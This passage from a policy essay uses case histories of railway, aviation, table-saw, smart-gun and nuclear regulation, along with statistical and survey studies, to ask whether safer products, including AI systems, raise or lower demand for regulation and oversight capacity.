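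The ICC's powers also grew one device at a time. It could enforce rules on couplers, brakes, boilers and eventually signals, but according to McDonald it had no general authority over railway safety. An inspector who noticed some other danger could point it out to the railway but could not make the railway fix it. Congress granted general authority only in 1970, to the Department of Transportation. For the previous 77 years, federal power over railway safety had been largely limited to specific safeguards that already existed.

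Congress did not require every safety device that had been invented. From 1903 the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) asked it to require block signals, which keep trains apart by letting only one at a time into each section of track. A bill appeared in every session from 1905, but none had passed by 1913. Railways meanwhile extended the signals voluntarily, from about 49,000 miles of track in 1906 to 76,000 in 1911. The ICC had admitted in 1907 that it lacked operating data on the signals' benefits, so the case for requiring them was harder to make than for couplers.

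### Collision warnings in airliners

Airlines and engineers spent decades trying to build a device that would warn pilots of other aircraft. NASA describes more than 20 years of tests in which the technology of the time could not produce a good enough design. When an airliner and a small plane collided over San Diego in September 1978, killing 144 people, the government could not require a warning device in every airliner because none was ready.

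In 1981 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) chose one design, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), and took responsibility for the research, prototypes and technical standards. TCAS queries the transponders of nearby aircraft by radio, works out from the replies whether any is on a collision course, and if so tells the pilots to climb or descend. The FAA wanted airlines to adopt it voluntarily.

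On 31 August 1986 a small plane struck an Aeroméxico airliner over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft and 15 on the ground. The following month the FAA's administrator, Donald Engen, abandoned the voluntary approach to collision avoidance systems. "We're going to force the issue," he told reporters, according to the Los Angeles Times (1986). In December 1987 Congress set deadlines for certifying the system and installing it in airliners with more than 30 seats. The FAA issued its final rule, *Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System* (1989), 28 months after the accident. Time's *Flying with TCAS II* put the price at about $80,000 a plane and more than $500 million for the American commercial fleet.

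After the San Diego collision, no device was available and the government required no equipment. TCAS looked promising from 1981 to 1986, but there was no comparable new disaster in those years, and the FAA left adoption to the airlines. TCAS became compulsory after the Cerritos collision, which happened when the device already existed. In this case, having a safeguard seems to have made the requirement possible, though it was not enough on its own.

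Engen also said that the technology was now ready after years of development, and the Los Angeles Times described Cerritos as his motive only "in part", so the FAA might have required TCAS a few years later without the accident. Officials could also cite two studies for the FAA, summarised by the GAO in 1988, that estimated how much TCAS would reduce near collisions, meaning cases where aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Earlier collisions were one reason the government had paid to develop TCAS, so accidents contributed to both the technology and the rule requiring it.

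The risk of a mid-air collision has since fallen by 90 per cent, thanks in part to TCAS, according to an FAA presentation cited by The Air Current. Engineers have developed a successor, ACAS X, but as with TCAS, the push to require it followed a disaster. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, first recommended that the FAA require ACAS X after a collision near Washington in January 2025 killed 67 people. The strong reaction after so many safe years fits the idea that expectations rise as harm falls, though such a deadly collision near the capital would probably have caused an outcry in any decade.

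### Table saws that stop on contact with skin

A table saw can cut off a finger faster than its user can react. In 1999 the inventor Stephen Gass developed a saw that runs a small electrical signal through the blade. Skin conducts electricity, so a touch changes the signal and triggers a brake that stops the blade within a few thousandths of a second, usually leaving a small cut. Manufacturers declined to license the invention, so Gass and his partners founded SawStop to sell it themselves.

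In 2003 the developers of SawStop, a system that stops a table saw's blade when it touches skin, petitioned the Consumer Product Safety Commission, the federal agency for household products, to require such protection on all table saws. The agency estimated that about 30,000 people a year needed emergency treatment for blade injuries. It began a rulemaking in October 2011, proposed a standard in May 2017 and published a revised proposal in November 2023. It withdrew the rulemaking in September 2025 (Consumer Product Safety Commission, 2025).

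The proposal failed even though the safeguard could be tested. An inspector would have moved a probe, standing in for a finger, towards the spinning blade at one metre a second. To pass, the blade could cut no more than 3.5 millimetres into the probe, a distance a finger travels in 3.5 thousandths of a second at that speed. SawStop had been selling saws with the technology for about two decades.

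Stigler's theory of regulation fits the politics well. SawStop stood to gain from a rule that would force its competitors to adopt technology it had patented, and those competitors were large, organised and opposed to the rule. In 2024 SawStop promised to give up one important patent if the rule took effect, but critics pointed out that it held many others. The SBA Office of Advocacy, which represents small businesses within the federal government, also objected. Its *Advocacy Comments on CPSC's Proposed Safety Standard for Table Saws* (2024) called the CPSC's analysis of the effects on small firms deficient and said the office's 2017 objections still applied.

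The final decision also depended on who ran the agency. The commission of 2023 had wanted to go ahead with the saw rule on much the same evidence. *CPSC Declares a Regulatory "Turning Point"*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes a court fight over the removal of commissioners shortly before the withdrawal. In the agency's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly Unsupported and Anti Competitive Rulemakings*, the acting chairman explained that the agency would no longer give priority to rules that imposed unnecessary costs, reduced competition or restricted consumer choice without reasonably advancing safety.

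Railway couplers and table saws both hurt people one at a time, so there was no single disaster to prompt legislatures to act. But railway workers had unions, while people injured by saws at home rarely organise. The railways also needed a common standard, whereas a saw with a brake works regardless of which saws other people use. Because anyone who wants the safer saw can buy it, opponents can reasonably argue that a mandate is unnecessary. That argument is weaker for employees and students, who use whatever saw is in the workshop. Still, having a safeguard on the market can reduce the demand for a rule as well as make the rule possible.

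### Handguns that fire only for their owners

New Jersey Legislature's *Chapter 130* (2002) set out a future requirement for "personalised" handguns, also called smart guns, which only an authorised user can fire, before the technology existed. It told the state's attorney general to watch for such a gun to reach the market. About two and a half years after one production model went on sale to dealers anywhere in the United States, dealers in New Jersey would be barred from selling any other kind of new handgun, except to the police. The legislature said it wanted to encourage manufacturers to develop the technology.

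New Jersey's smart gun law had the opposite of its intended effect. MPR News' *A New Jersey law that's kept smart guns off shelves nationwide* (2014) explained that a single sale in any state could start the countdown to a ban on ordinary handguns in New Jersey. Opponents of the ban therefore had a reason to keep smart guns out of every shop in the country. In 2014 a Maryland dealer planned to sell the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that fired only when it was close to a special wristwatch, but he received death threats and dropped the plan.

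The Brady Campaign, a gun-control group, sued that May to make the attorney general report that the iP1 met the law's definition. In November the acting attorney general concluded that it didn't, because anyone could fire the pistol while the watch was within range. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, welcomed the decision in *N.J. Attorney General Rejects Brady Campaign Bid to Trigger Handgun Ban* (2014). Three years later a hacker showed that cheap magnets held beside the pistol let it fire without the watch, so the doubts about this model were reasonable.

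If a gun company expects to earn $2 million from a smart gun but lose $5 million in New Jersey sales of ordinary handguns once the ban begins, it will keep the smart gun off the market even if the gun works perfectly. The same can happen under any law that imposes a costly requirement on an industry as soon as one firm shows that the requirement is feasible. Firms then have a reason not to show it, and their customers may have a reason to stop any firm that tries.

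Other causes may also have kept smart guns out of shops. The iP1 was an expensive small-calibre pistol, and many gun owners distrusted electronics in a weapon they might need in an emergency. But some supporters of the 2002 law came to blame its design. Loretta Weinberg, the law's main champion in the state senate, offered in 2014 to repeal it if the National Rifle Association would stop obstructing smart guns. In 2019, according to the New Jersey Assembly Democrats, a sponsor of the law's replacement said that the ban on other handguns had in effect restricted access to personalised ones.

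The replacement, *Establishes commission to approve personalized handguns* (2019), dropped the ban. It created a commission to set performance standards and keep a list of approved models, and it requires most dealers to offer at least one of them. *Smart Guns in New Jersey*, by the gun-control group Giffords, notes that the old mandate was law from 2003 to 2019 but never took effect.

### Advanced reactors and a faster nuclear regulator

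In the nuclear industry, the promise of safer reactors has become an argument for easing oversight. Most existing reactors need pumps and a power supply to keep the core cool in an emergency. Many newer designs, called advanced reactors in the United States, instead rely on gravity and the natural movement of hot fluids, and some are small enough to contain much less radioactive material. A 2019 US law defined an advanced reactor as one with significant improvements over existing reactors, and listed "additional inherent safety features" as the first example.

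The developers have a fair complaint. Congress and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wrote many of the rules with large water-cooled reactors in mind, and some of them make little sense for a small reactor that works differently. One developer, NuScale, has said it spent over $500 million preparing a single design for the NRC's review.

The ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024 after the Senate passed it 88 to 2, addressed this complaint. It lowered the hourly fees that the NRC charges developers of advanced reactors for reviewing their applications. It also told the agency to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. But Congress also added to the NRC's capacity by giving it more freedom to hire specialists and pay them well. Legislators wanted faster reviews and accepted that these would need skilled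 reviewers.

President Trump's executive order of May 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, went much further. It gives the NRC 18 months to revise all its regulations. Under the new rules, the agency must decide within 18 months whether a new reactor can be built and operated, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. The order also tells the agency to cut its staff, although the parts that license new reactors may grow. It calls for a quicker review of designs that the defence or energy departments have already tested and found safe.

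Safety was only part of the argument for the order. In its text, the White House complains that the United States authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that have since been completed, and only a fraction of that number afterwards. It also presents nuclear power as a way to reduce dependence on rival countries and to supply industries such as AI. A government with those aims might have wanted faster licensing even if the new designs had been no safer than the old ones, but the safety claims made the change easier to defend.

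Few of these designs have any commercial operating record in the United States, so the evidence for their safety comes from calculations and tests that the NRC has to check. A deadline does no harm if the agency has enough experts to meet it, but if it has too few, it has to examine less, approve what it hasn't examined, or refuse applications it might have granted.

Lighter rules can depend on verification. In 2023 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) changed its emergency-planning rules for small and advanced reactors. A large plant normally has an emergency zone that extends about ten miles. The developer of a new design may now use a smaller zone if it can show that the radiation dose beyond the boundary would stay below a set limit in a serious accident. The NRC therefore needs staff who can judge whether the developer has shown this.

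### Delegated aircraft certification and the 737 MAX

In delegated oversight, a regulator lets the regulated firm or a private body do part of the checking. The FAA has certified aircraft this way for decades. It authorises a unit inside a manufacturer to approve parts of a design on its behalf, though the company pays the unit's members. FAA engineers oversee the unit and keep some decisions for themselves. This saves the government a great deal of money, and the company's engineers often know the aircraft better than anyone else.

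A strong safety record made it easy to defend delegating more certification work to aircraft manufacturers. From February 2009 to April 2018, no passenger died in an accident on an American airliner. Manufacturers wanted quicker approvals to help them compete, and on 5 October 2018 a new law required the FAA to delegate fully to approved manufacturers unless it found a safety or public-interest reason not to. On 29 October, a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea near Jakarta, and another crashed in Ethiopia the following March. The two crashes killed 346 people, and regulators around the world grounded the aircraft after the second.

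The new law came too late to affect the design, which the FAA had approved in 2017. Boeing had added software, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor activated it. During development, Boeing had increased how far MCAS could move part of the tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, and key FAA certification engineers did not learn of the change. The FAA depended on Boeing for much of the information it needed to decide which parts of the aircraft to review itself.

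House investigators concluded that the FAA's oversight had been insufficient after it delegated significant parts of certification to Boeing, and they described a "culture of concealment" at the company. The Congressional Research Service's *Boeing 737 Max to Fly Again, Clouded by Certification Concerns* summarises their findings. It also reports that, before the crashes, the FAA and the industry had considered requiring manufacturers to adopt safety management systems, which are company-wide procedures for finding and controlling risks, but settled on a voluntary standard. This is a documented example of self-regulation pre-empting a compulsory rule, although nobody can know whether a compulsory system would have caught the fault in MCAS.

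In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*. It kept delegation but limited it by requiring the FAA to do more of its own work on critical safety features before a company can approve them. It also required safety management systems and protected whistleblowers. AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"* reports that the act authorised more than $75 million to strengthen the FAA's technical workforce. According to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Certification Reform Efforts*, the agency has since put permanent staff in an office that oversees delegation, and its own employees now approve or reject each new member of the manufacturers' units.

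Aviation became extremely safe while the FAA was delegating, so the crashes don't prove that delegation always fails. The evidence better supports the view that a regulator has to keep enough experts to know which decisions it can safely delegate, and a long run without accidents makes those experts look dispensable. The pressure to delegate also returns after oversight tightens. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, and the FAA sent more inspectors into Boeing's factories. By September 2025 it was letting Boeing resume some of the final safety sign-offs on new aircraft that the FAA had taken away after the crashes.

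### The cases by type of safety and response

In the table, "capacity" means money, staff or expertise for checking. A rule that never took effect does not count as growth. The 737 MAX has two rows because Congress moved in opposite directions before and after the crashes.

| Case | What "safer" meant | Rules for developers | Capacity | What prompted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Railway brakes and couplers, 1893 | Verifiable safety: inspectors could see and test the equipment | Grew | Grew from 1899 | Steady casualties, union pressure and the need for one standard |
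| Airliner collision warnings, 1989 | Verifiable safety: tests and risk studies | Grew | No clear change | The Cerritos collision, once the device was ready |
| Table saws, 2003–2025 | Verifiable safety: a test with a probe | Did not grow | Did not grow | Industry opposition and new leadership at the agency |
| Personalised handguns, 2002–2019 | Verifiable safety in principle, but the iP1 did not meet the definition | Ban never took effect; a duty to stock approved models replaced it | A small commission from 2019 | Opposition to the ban |
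| ADVANCE Act, 2024 | Safety claimed for new designs, with little experience of use | Lighter | Grew, through hiring powers | Demand for energy and complaints about slow licensing |
| Order on the NRC, 2025 | Safety claimed for new designs, with little experience of use | Lighter | Cut overall, with room for growth in new licensing | Demand for energy and rivalry with other countries |
| Aircraft certification before the crashes | Observed safety and voluntary safeguards | Lighter | Manufacturers did more of the checking | Pressure for faster approvals |
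| Aircraft certification, 2020 | The crashes had discredited the earlier claims of safety | Grew | Grew | 346 deaths |

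## Statistical studies of accidents, trust and regulation

To find out how often disasters lead to more regulation, researchers need to compare many events or places, including those where nothing changed.

### Disasters and votes in Congress

In *Environmental disasters as risk regulation catalysts?* (2007), the economist Matthew Kahn tested whether members of the US House of Representatives become more willing to regulate after a disaster. He studied five disasters: the toxic waste at Love Canal in New York State, the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the gas leak at Bhopal in India, and the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in Alaska. His sample was 380 House votes from 1973 to 2002 that the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group, had picked as important. Fifteen of them followed soon after one of the disasters and dealt with the same danger. Kahn compared each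 representative's votes on those 15 with their votes on other environmental questions in the same year.

Representatives were 5.4 percentage points less likely to take the environmental side in the votes that followed disasters. They were also 2.1 points more likely to miss those votes, compared with an average absence rate of 9.8 per cent.

Kahn thinks the post-disaster bills were more ambitious than ordinary environmental bills. Their sponsors took the environmental side in 73 per cent of their own votes, compared with 57 per cent for sponsors of ordinary bills. When he allowed for the sponsor's record, using votes up to 1998, the effect shrank from 3.3 points to 0.7, too small to distinguish from zero. So disasters seem to have brought stricter proposals to a vote without making the average member more willing to support them.

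Responses varied widely around the average. Support was 15 points higher than usual on Love Canal bills and 27 points lower on Chernobyl bills. A representative who took no campaign money from corporations was 5.7 points more likely than usual to take the environmental side after a disaster, and each extra 10 points in the corporate share of a member's donations lowered that likelihood by 7.5 points. Kahn says in *Environmental Disasters Reduce the Likelihood of Pro-Green Votes by Members of Congress* (2007) that disasters "polarize the Congress", but members of the two parties responded about equally to every disaster except Bhopal.

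The study's main weakness is its choice of votes. The League usually leaves out questions on which nearly everyone agrees, and those included money for inspectors. The House voted on at least five proposals about nuclear power after Three Mile Island:

| Proposal | For | Against | In Kahn's sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add $5 million for training on-site nuclear inspectors | 350 | 10 | No |
| Make the NRC report which reactors met specific safety rules | 217 | 161 | Yes |
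| End the Clinch River breeder reactor and study an alternative | 182 | 237 | Yes |
| Bar new operating licences in states without an approved evacuation plan | 147 | 235 | Yes |
| Halt new construction permits for six months | 135 | 254 | Yes |

The proposals to restrict the industry failed, while the one to add oversight capacity passed almost unanimously. One vote can't establish a pattern, but it shows that a legislature can reject stricter rules after an accident and still pay for more inspection. The sample also covers only 15 bills and five disasters, despite containing many thousands of individual votes, so one unusual bill could change the result.

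### Natural hazards in 85 countries

*Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries. Under a United Nations agreement, their governments had scored their own progress on 22 measures for reducing disaster risk, such as early warning, from 1 to 5. The researchers tested whether average scores rose more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 in countries where floods, earthquakes and other hazards had been unusually frequent or severe in the first period, by the country's own historical standards.

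Countries with more events, deaths, people affected or economic losses did not improve more. The relationship was very weak and slightly negative on all four measures. About three-quarters of the countries reported some improvement, but the average gain was small, from 0.12 points in high-income countries to 0.26 in lower-middle-income ones.

The scores are a weak measure of policy. Officials usually graded their own government's work, and nobody outside the government verified the grades. Japan reported no change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, even though its government replaced its nuclear regulator with a more independent one in 2012. An average of 22 general measures can easily fail to reflect a new agency. Most governments also have long experience of floods and storms, so the result may not apply to the first disaster caused by a new technology.

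### Why case histories and averages disagree

Disasters can cause major reforms in some countries even if their average effect is weak. Suppose that 100 countries each have a disaster. Ten respond with reforms that raise their scores by a full point, and the other 90 spend so much on rebuilding that their scores fall by a tenth of a point. The average change is a gain of one-hundredth of a point. A historian who studies one of the ten will correctly conclude that the disaster caused the reform, even though a statistician who studies all 100 will correctly report almost no average effect.

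Nohrstedt and colleagues found pairs of countries that differed in this way. Chile and Japan are both rich, and both had disaster losses far above their long-term averages. Chile reported an improvement of 0.85 points, the second-largest in the sample, while Japan reported none. The severity of the losses doesn't explain this difference, which may instead come from the political conditions that Kingdon and Birkland describe.

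The location of the harm may be one such condition. In a study of senators' votes after natural disasters, Elliott cites earlier evidence that members of Congress vote for more environmental legislation when their own state has had unusual weather. Kahn likewise found that representatives from the Northeast, where Love Canal is, increased their support for Love Canal bills.

### Distrust and the amount of regulation

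Countries where people distrust companies tend to regulate them more. *Regulation and Distrust* (Aghion, Algan and colleagues, 2010) compared up to 57 countries. It measured distrust with international surveys, and regulation by the number of steps needed to open a business legally. Allowing for income, education and population, a country where an extra 10 per cent of people had no confidence in major companies had about 16 per cent more steps. Distrust of other people in general accounted for about a third of the variation in this measure of regulation, and about a tenth in how strictly countries regulate employment. The correlation did not hold among poor countries.

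Their explanation is that people who expect businesses to cheat or pollute want the government to restrict them, even if officials are corrupt. In their model, a business produces 0.5 on average, and dishonest owners also cause harm. If everyone is dishonest and each business causes harm of 2, an unregulated economy loses 1.5 per person. Under regulation, dishonest officials sell permits for bribes, and only the more productive half of businesses can afford one. The loss falls to about 0.6, so voters prefer a corrupt regulator to none. If only a tenth of people are dishonest, the unregulated economy gains 0.3 per person. Regulation would eliminate that gain, because honest officials refuse every application and honest owners won't pay bribes. With these numbers, voters choose regulation when more than about 27 per cent of people are dishonest.

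Surveys of individuals support the first step in this explanation. Among about 64,000 people, those with no confidence in major companies supported greater government responsibility more strongly than others in the same country did, but only by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale.

The main problem with the comparison between countries is that regulation may also create distrust. It does in the model, because parents who expect their children to live among bribe-takers have less reason to teach them honesty. Aghion and colleagues could not separate the effect of distrust on regulation from the effect of regulation on distrust with the usual method, which needs something that affects regulation but has no separate effect on trust. Legal tradition was one candidate, but the European colonists who brought their legal traditions to other countries may also have brought their attitudes to trust.

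If safer AI made people trust its developers more, this theory would predict less demand for regulation. That would count against the safer-systems expectation, though the effect might be small. If safer AI reduced the share of people with no confidence in major companies by 5 percentage points, a country with ten steps for opening a business would end up with a little over nine, even if the whole correlation were due to distrust causing regulation. People may also trust AI developers more without changing their opinion of companies in general.

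The result could be different if safety can be verified. Officials in the model can't tell honest owners from dishonest ones, so regulation blocks both. If honest inspectors could identify and stop only the dishonest tenth of owners, the economy would gain 0.45 per person instead of the 0.3 it gains without regulation. A reliable test would make regulation worthwhile in a fairly trusting country that would otherwise have none. Also, the number of steps to open a business measures rules, not capacity.

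### Accidents and agency budgets

It is hard to study whether accidents lead governments to spend more on oversight, because that spending may also prevent accidents. Suppose two countries each have 50 chemical accidents a year, but one has a dangerous industry and many inspectors, while the other has a safer industry and few inspectors. Comparing them would show no connection between accidents and budgets, even if the first country hired its inspectors because of the danger and they prevented hundreds of accidents. A better study would follow agencies over time and compare those whose industry had a sudden accident with similar agencies whose industry did not.

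Kahn compared what happened to regulators after the five disasters he studied, though without a statistical test. The scale of the harm did not predict how much the government spent in response. Bhopal killed more than 2,000 people, and Congress responded by making American factories report their toxic emissions. In 2004 the office that ran this reporting programme had $6.6 million of the Environmental Protection Agency's $8.4 billion budget. Love Canal led to Superfund, a toxic waste cleanup programme on which the agency had spent about $30 billion by 2000.

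Kahn argues that spending depends on how much work the government has to do itself. Under Superfund, the government had to examine thousands of abandoned waste sites, and often there was no company left to fine. There were few nuclear plants, and the government could make their owners pay for mistakes. Kahn therefore considers the growth in nuclear regulation after Three Mile Island minor. It was small compared with Superfund, but the NRC's spending on inspection and enforcement still rose by more than half in two years.

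If Kahn is right, governments might create only a small regulator for frontier AI even after a serious accident, because few companies develop it and the government can fine them. Critical software is spread across many more organisations, and some of it no longer has a maker to repair it, so government might have to do more of the work. Kahn's explanation leaves out that a small industry can still need expensive oversight if each inspection is difficult.

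Chernobyl had little effect on the NRC's size. The agency concluded that American reactors' different designs and stronger containment already dealt with the causes of the accident. This conclusion may have been correct, but it seems to have weakened the case for expanding the agency.

No published study seems to have tested whether AI incidents increase the budgets or staff of oversight bodies. Few countries have a body that tests frontier models, and most of those bodies are only a few years old. Recorded incidents are also a poor measure of danger, because a better-funded body may find more of them. The nearest evidence is a forum post, *Exploring known unknowns in the AI regulatory landscape*, which compared global news coverage of AI and nuclear energy with a hand-made list of regulatory events from 2015 to 2025. It found that new capabilities drive coverage and that coverage tends to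 go with more regulation, whether or not the news is alarming. But any two things that grew over that decade would be correlated, and the post did not measure budgets.

### Which American states legislate on AI

There is more research on AI bills in American states, which differ in politics and wealth but share a federal government. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) studied 385 bills across all 50 states, looking for combinations of conditions shared by states with many bills. One was a Democratic-leaning electorate with a young population, and another was high income with a Democratic governor. States with few bills tended to have a Republican-leaning electorate, an older and poorer population, or an older population with a Republican governor.

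This method does not estimate how many extra bills a Democratic governor or a richer population brings. With only 50 states, many combinations are based on just a few states. The study did not test whether AI incidents or laws in neighbouring states had any effect.

Introducing a bill is also much easier than passing one. Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* reported that by late June 2025 New York had introduced the most AI measures that year, but Texas had passed the most. Denford and colleagues' follow-up, *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills* (2026), found that the combination of high income and a Democratic-leaning electorate was associated with bills not passing. They speculate that rich, innovative states have technology companies strong enough to stop bills. But they counted bills still pending in October 2025 as not passed, so some of these may have become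 law later.

Bills on "responsible governance" did best, with 44 of 114 passed. Denford and colleagues suspect that these were routine bills for building institutions, which attract little opposition. That is broadly consistent with the 1979 vote on nuclear inspectors, though many of these bills may concern state agencies' own use of AI. States with weak business sectors tended not to pass AI bills. The researchers suggest that such states lack companies to supply expert testimony and push bills forward. Stigler's theory of regulation implies that those companies would expect something in return.

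Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation*, also examined how individual legislators voted. They report that states made less AI policy when unemployment and inflation were rising, and that Democrats and liberals were more likely to support consumer protection in the use of AI. Legislators may be more reluctant to burden a promising industry when the economy is weak, or they may be busy with other problems.

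The party pattern may already be changing. Fortune (2026) reported that states had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, including bills from Republicans, despite President Trump's order against state AI laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where state AI legislation stands half way into 2026* (2026) found that Republican-led and Democratic-led states had both passed new restrictions on data centres, which house the computers AI runs on. A forecast based on party control in 2025 could therefore soon be out of date.

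Other states' bills influence at least the wording of new ones. ACLU and CNTR (2026), a civil liberties group and a research centre at Brown University, used software to compare 1,804 state and federal bills and found that legislators often borrow and refine language from other bills. Shared wording doesn't show that one state's bill caused another state to act, because the second state might have legislated anyway. There seems to be no comparable study of what predicts AI laws across countries.

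### Why counting laws is misleading

Counts of AI bills vary by source. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) used a database with 1,065 state AI bills active in 2025, almost three times as many as Denford and colleagues counted. It also noted that very few became law.

Even an accurate count of laws would be a poor measure of oversight capacity. Suppose one state passes ten laws against different kinds of fake video and leaves enforcement to its existing prosecutors. Another passes one law that creates a laboratory with 20 engineers and the right to test any model sold in the state. The first state has ten times as many AI laws, but only the second can examine a model. A count would also omit capacity created without a law, as the US government did with CAISI.

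## Experiments and surveys on the demand for regulation

Experiments can test whether companies' precautions change the demand for regulation, and they do so more directly than comparisons of countries or states. Researchers have run such experiments on environmental and animal-welfare rules, and two of the results seem to contradict each other.

### When a whole industry volunteers

Malhotra and colleagues tested whether voluntary programmes reduce Americans' demand for strict rules. Between 2013 and 2016 they surveyed activists, the general public and government officials on six environmental issues.

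One issue was a ban on selling bluefin tuna. Respondents read an argument for the ban (few of the fish are left) and one against it (people would lose their jobs), then gave their opinion. They answered the question twice more, imagining once that every tuna company had agreed to stay out of part of the waters where the fish live, and once that only half of the companies had. The researchers randomized the order of these two scenarios and whether the companies would give up 40 or 20 per cent of the waters.

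The other issues followed the same pattern. For cars, the proposed rule required at least 60 miles per gallon by 2020, and the companies promised either 50 or 40. The promise of 40 was close to what existing rules already required.

The table shows how far support for the strict rule fell on a scale from 0 to 100. Each range covers the first, second and third issues that people saw.

| Group | Respondents | All firms, ambitious programme | All firms, modest programme | Half of firms, either programme |
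|---|---|---|---|---|
| People linked to Audubon, a bird conservation society | 2,374 | 20–21 | 13–16 | 1–3 |
| Signers of a climate petition | 1,722 | 17–19 | 10–13 | About 0–1 |
| Government officials | 923 | 11–12 | 7–10 | About 0–2 |

Respondents answered on a seven-point scale, so one step equals about 17 points. A 12-point fall is equivalent to seven in ten officials each moving one step away from the strict rule.

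Officials responded much more to how much of the industry took part in a programme than to how ambitious the programme was. Extending a programme from half of the industry to all of it lowered their support for the rule by a further 8 to 12 points, while making an industry-wide programme more ambitious lowered it by only 1 to 4. A sample of 1,708 members of the public also responded more to wider participation, but did not distinguish between ambitious and modest programmes. Two more experiments in 2018, each with about 2,000 people, gave the same result. An industry that wants to calm the public may therefore gain little from promising more than the minimum.

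The order of the questions exaggerates the importance of full participation, because a programme covering half an industry looks poor to someone who has just imagined the whole industry joining. In the first scenario each person saw, a half-industry programme lowered support by 6 to 8 points among the Audubon group and by 4 points among officials. An industry-wide programme lowered it by 17 to 19 points among the Audubon group and by 9 points among officials.

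A second survey of 608 officials tested more levels of participation. Support for the strict rule fell by 1 to 4 points when half of the companies joined, 4 or 5 when three-quarters joined, 7 to 11 when 95 per cent joined and 12 to 16 when all joined. In a 2017 draft, Malhotra and colleagues wrote that voluntary action reduced demand for regulation "only when nearly all companies" took part. In the published article, they say the effect was strongest when all companies joined, which fits these numbers better.

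Frontier AI comes from a few large developers, so full participation is easier to arrange than in fishing. If one of five developers refused to join a voluntary programme, participation would be 80 per cent. If officials reacted as they did to the environmental programmes, their support for a strict rule would then fall by perhaps 5 to 8 points, instead of 12 to 16 with full participation. This assumes that officials count companies, though they might care more about how many people use each company's models.

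The experiments probably overstate what a real promise would achieve, because respondents had to suppose that the companies took the promised steps and so had no reason to wonder whether any were cheating. In Egorov and Harstad's strategic model of self-regulation, a firm that can't make a credible promise gains much less time.

About 9 per cent of the officials whom Malhotra and colleagues invited completed the first survey, and about 6 per cent completed the second. Most respondents worked in local government. Only about 100 in the first survey and about 36 in the second worked at the federal level, and these included staff as well as elected politicians. Local officials' opinions of a tuna ban are weak evidence of how members of Congress would vote on an AI testing budget.

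The effects in the 2018 experiments were nearly the same for people who were asked only once, after they had read about a programme. This group was included to test whether asking people the same question repeatedly pushes them to change their answer.

### Announcements that increase support for a law

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, ran two studies of how companies' adoption of contested practices, such as sustainable forestry and cage-free eggs, affects public support for laws requiring those practices. Their result is more encouraging for those who hope that safer practice leads to stronger rules.

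Dana and Nadler began with two opposite hypotheses about how people respond when companies announce changes. People might think that companies were already dealing with the problem and see less need for a law, or a company's decision might make them notice a problem that needed regulation. They found that announced changes can increase support for legislation, but that the effect differs with people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when they explain a proposal to the public.

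The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* gives examples of how companies' actions might change people's views. If McDonald's stops buying eggs from caged hens, its customers might become more willing to ban cages. If a large energy company publicly accepts that climate change is real, its shareholders might start to believe it too. A company can be more persuasive than an activist when it seems to be speaking against its own interest.

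Elected officials may be harder to persuade. *How effective are activist CEOs* (Bainbridge, 2023) quotes a summary of two experiments on 500 American elected officials. In one, a random half read a message in favour of police reform from the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives. The message did not change their opinions, whatever their party. However, chief executives have no special knowledge of policing, so officials might pay more attention to an AI company that described the dangers of its own product.

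### How both results could be right

Dana and Nadler measured support for a law that would require what the company was already doing, while Malhotra and colleagues measured support for a law that went much further than the voluntary programme. If several car companies promise 50 miles per gallon, someone could support a legal minimum of 50, since it is clearly achievable, but lose interest in a minimum of 60. A survey about the 50 mpg minimum would then find that voluntary action increases support for regulation, and a survey about the 60 mpg minimum would find the opposite.

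Another difference is how many companies a law would still affect. If one restaurant chain gives up caged eggs, a law would still change what every other chain does, but once every company has given them up, a law would have little immediate effect, though it would stop companies from changing back.

Malhotra and colleagues' design would also miss one effect that Dana and Nadler had in mind, in which a voluntary programme draws people's attention to a problem. All the respondents in the experiment had read about the environmental problem before they heard of any programme. Outside an experiment, a company's announcement may be how many people first hear of a danger. For example, a fishing company's promise might help bluefin tuna if it led the evening news, even if the same promise would reduce support for a ban among people who already knew the fish were scarce.

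Political orientation could also produce different averages. If a company's endorsement wins over people who trust business and puts off people who don't, the average effect depends on how many of each are in the sample. The same endorsement could then help a bill in one state and hurt it in another.

The difference in the laws seems the most useful explanation for AI because it leads to a testable prediction. If most developers announced that they let outsiders test their models, support should rise for a law requiring such tests and fall for a law requiring a government licence before release. That result would support the argument that governments can require a safeguard that already exists, but only for rules about as strict as the safeguard itself. The announcements would also make stricter rules harder to pass.

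To test how AI companies' own testing affects support for regulation, a researcher could tell randomly assigned groups that all companies test their models, that only some do, or that independent inspectors have confirmed the results. Each group would then say whether it supported mandatory tests, licensing, and funding for government testers. Comparing responses to unconfirmed and confirmed tests would separate the effect of voluntary safeguards from that of verifiable safety, which the environmental experiments do not distinguish.

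### The feeling that enough has been done

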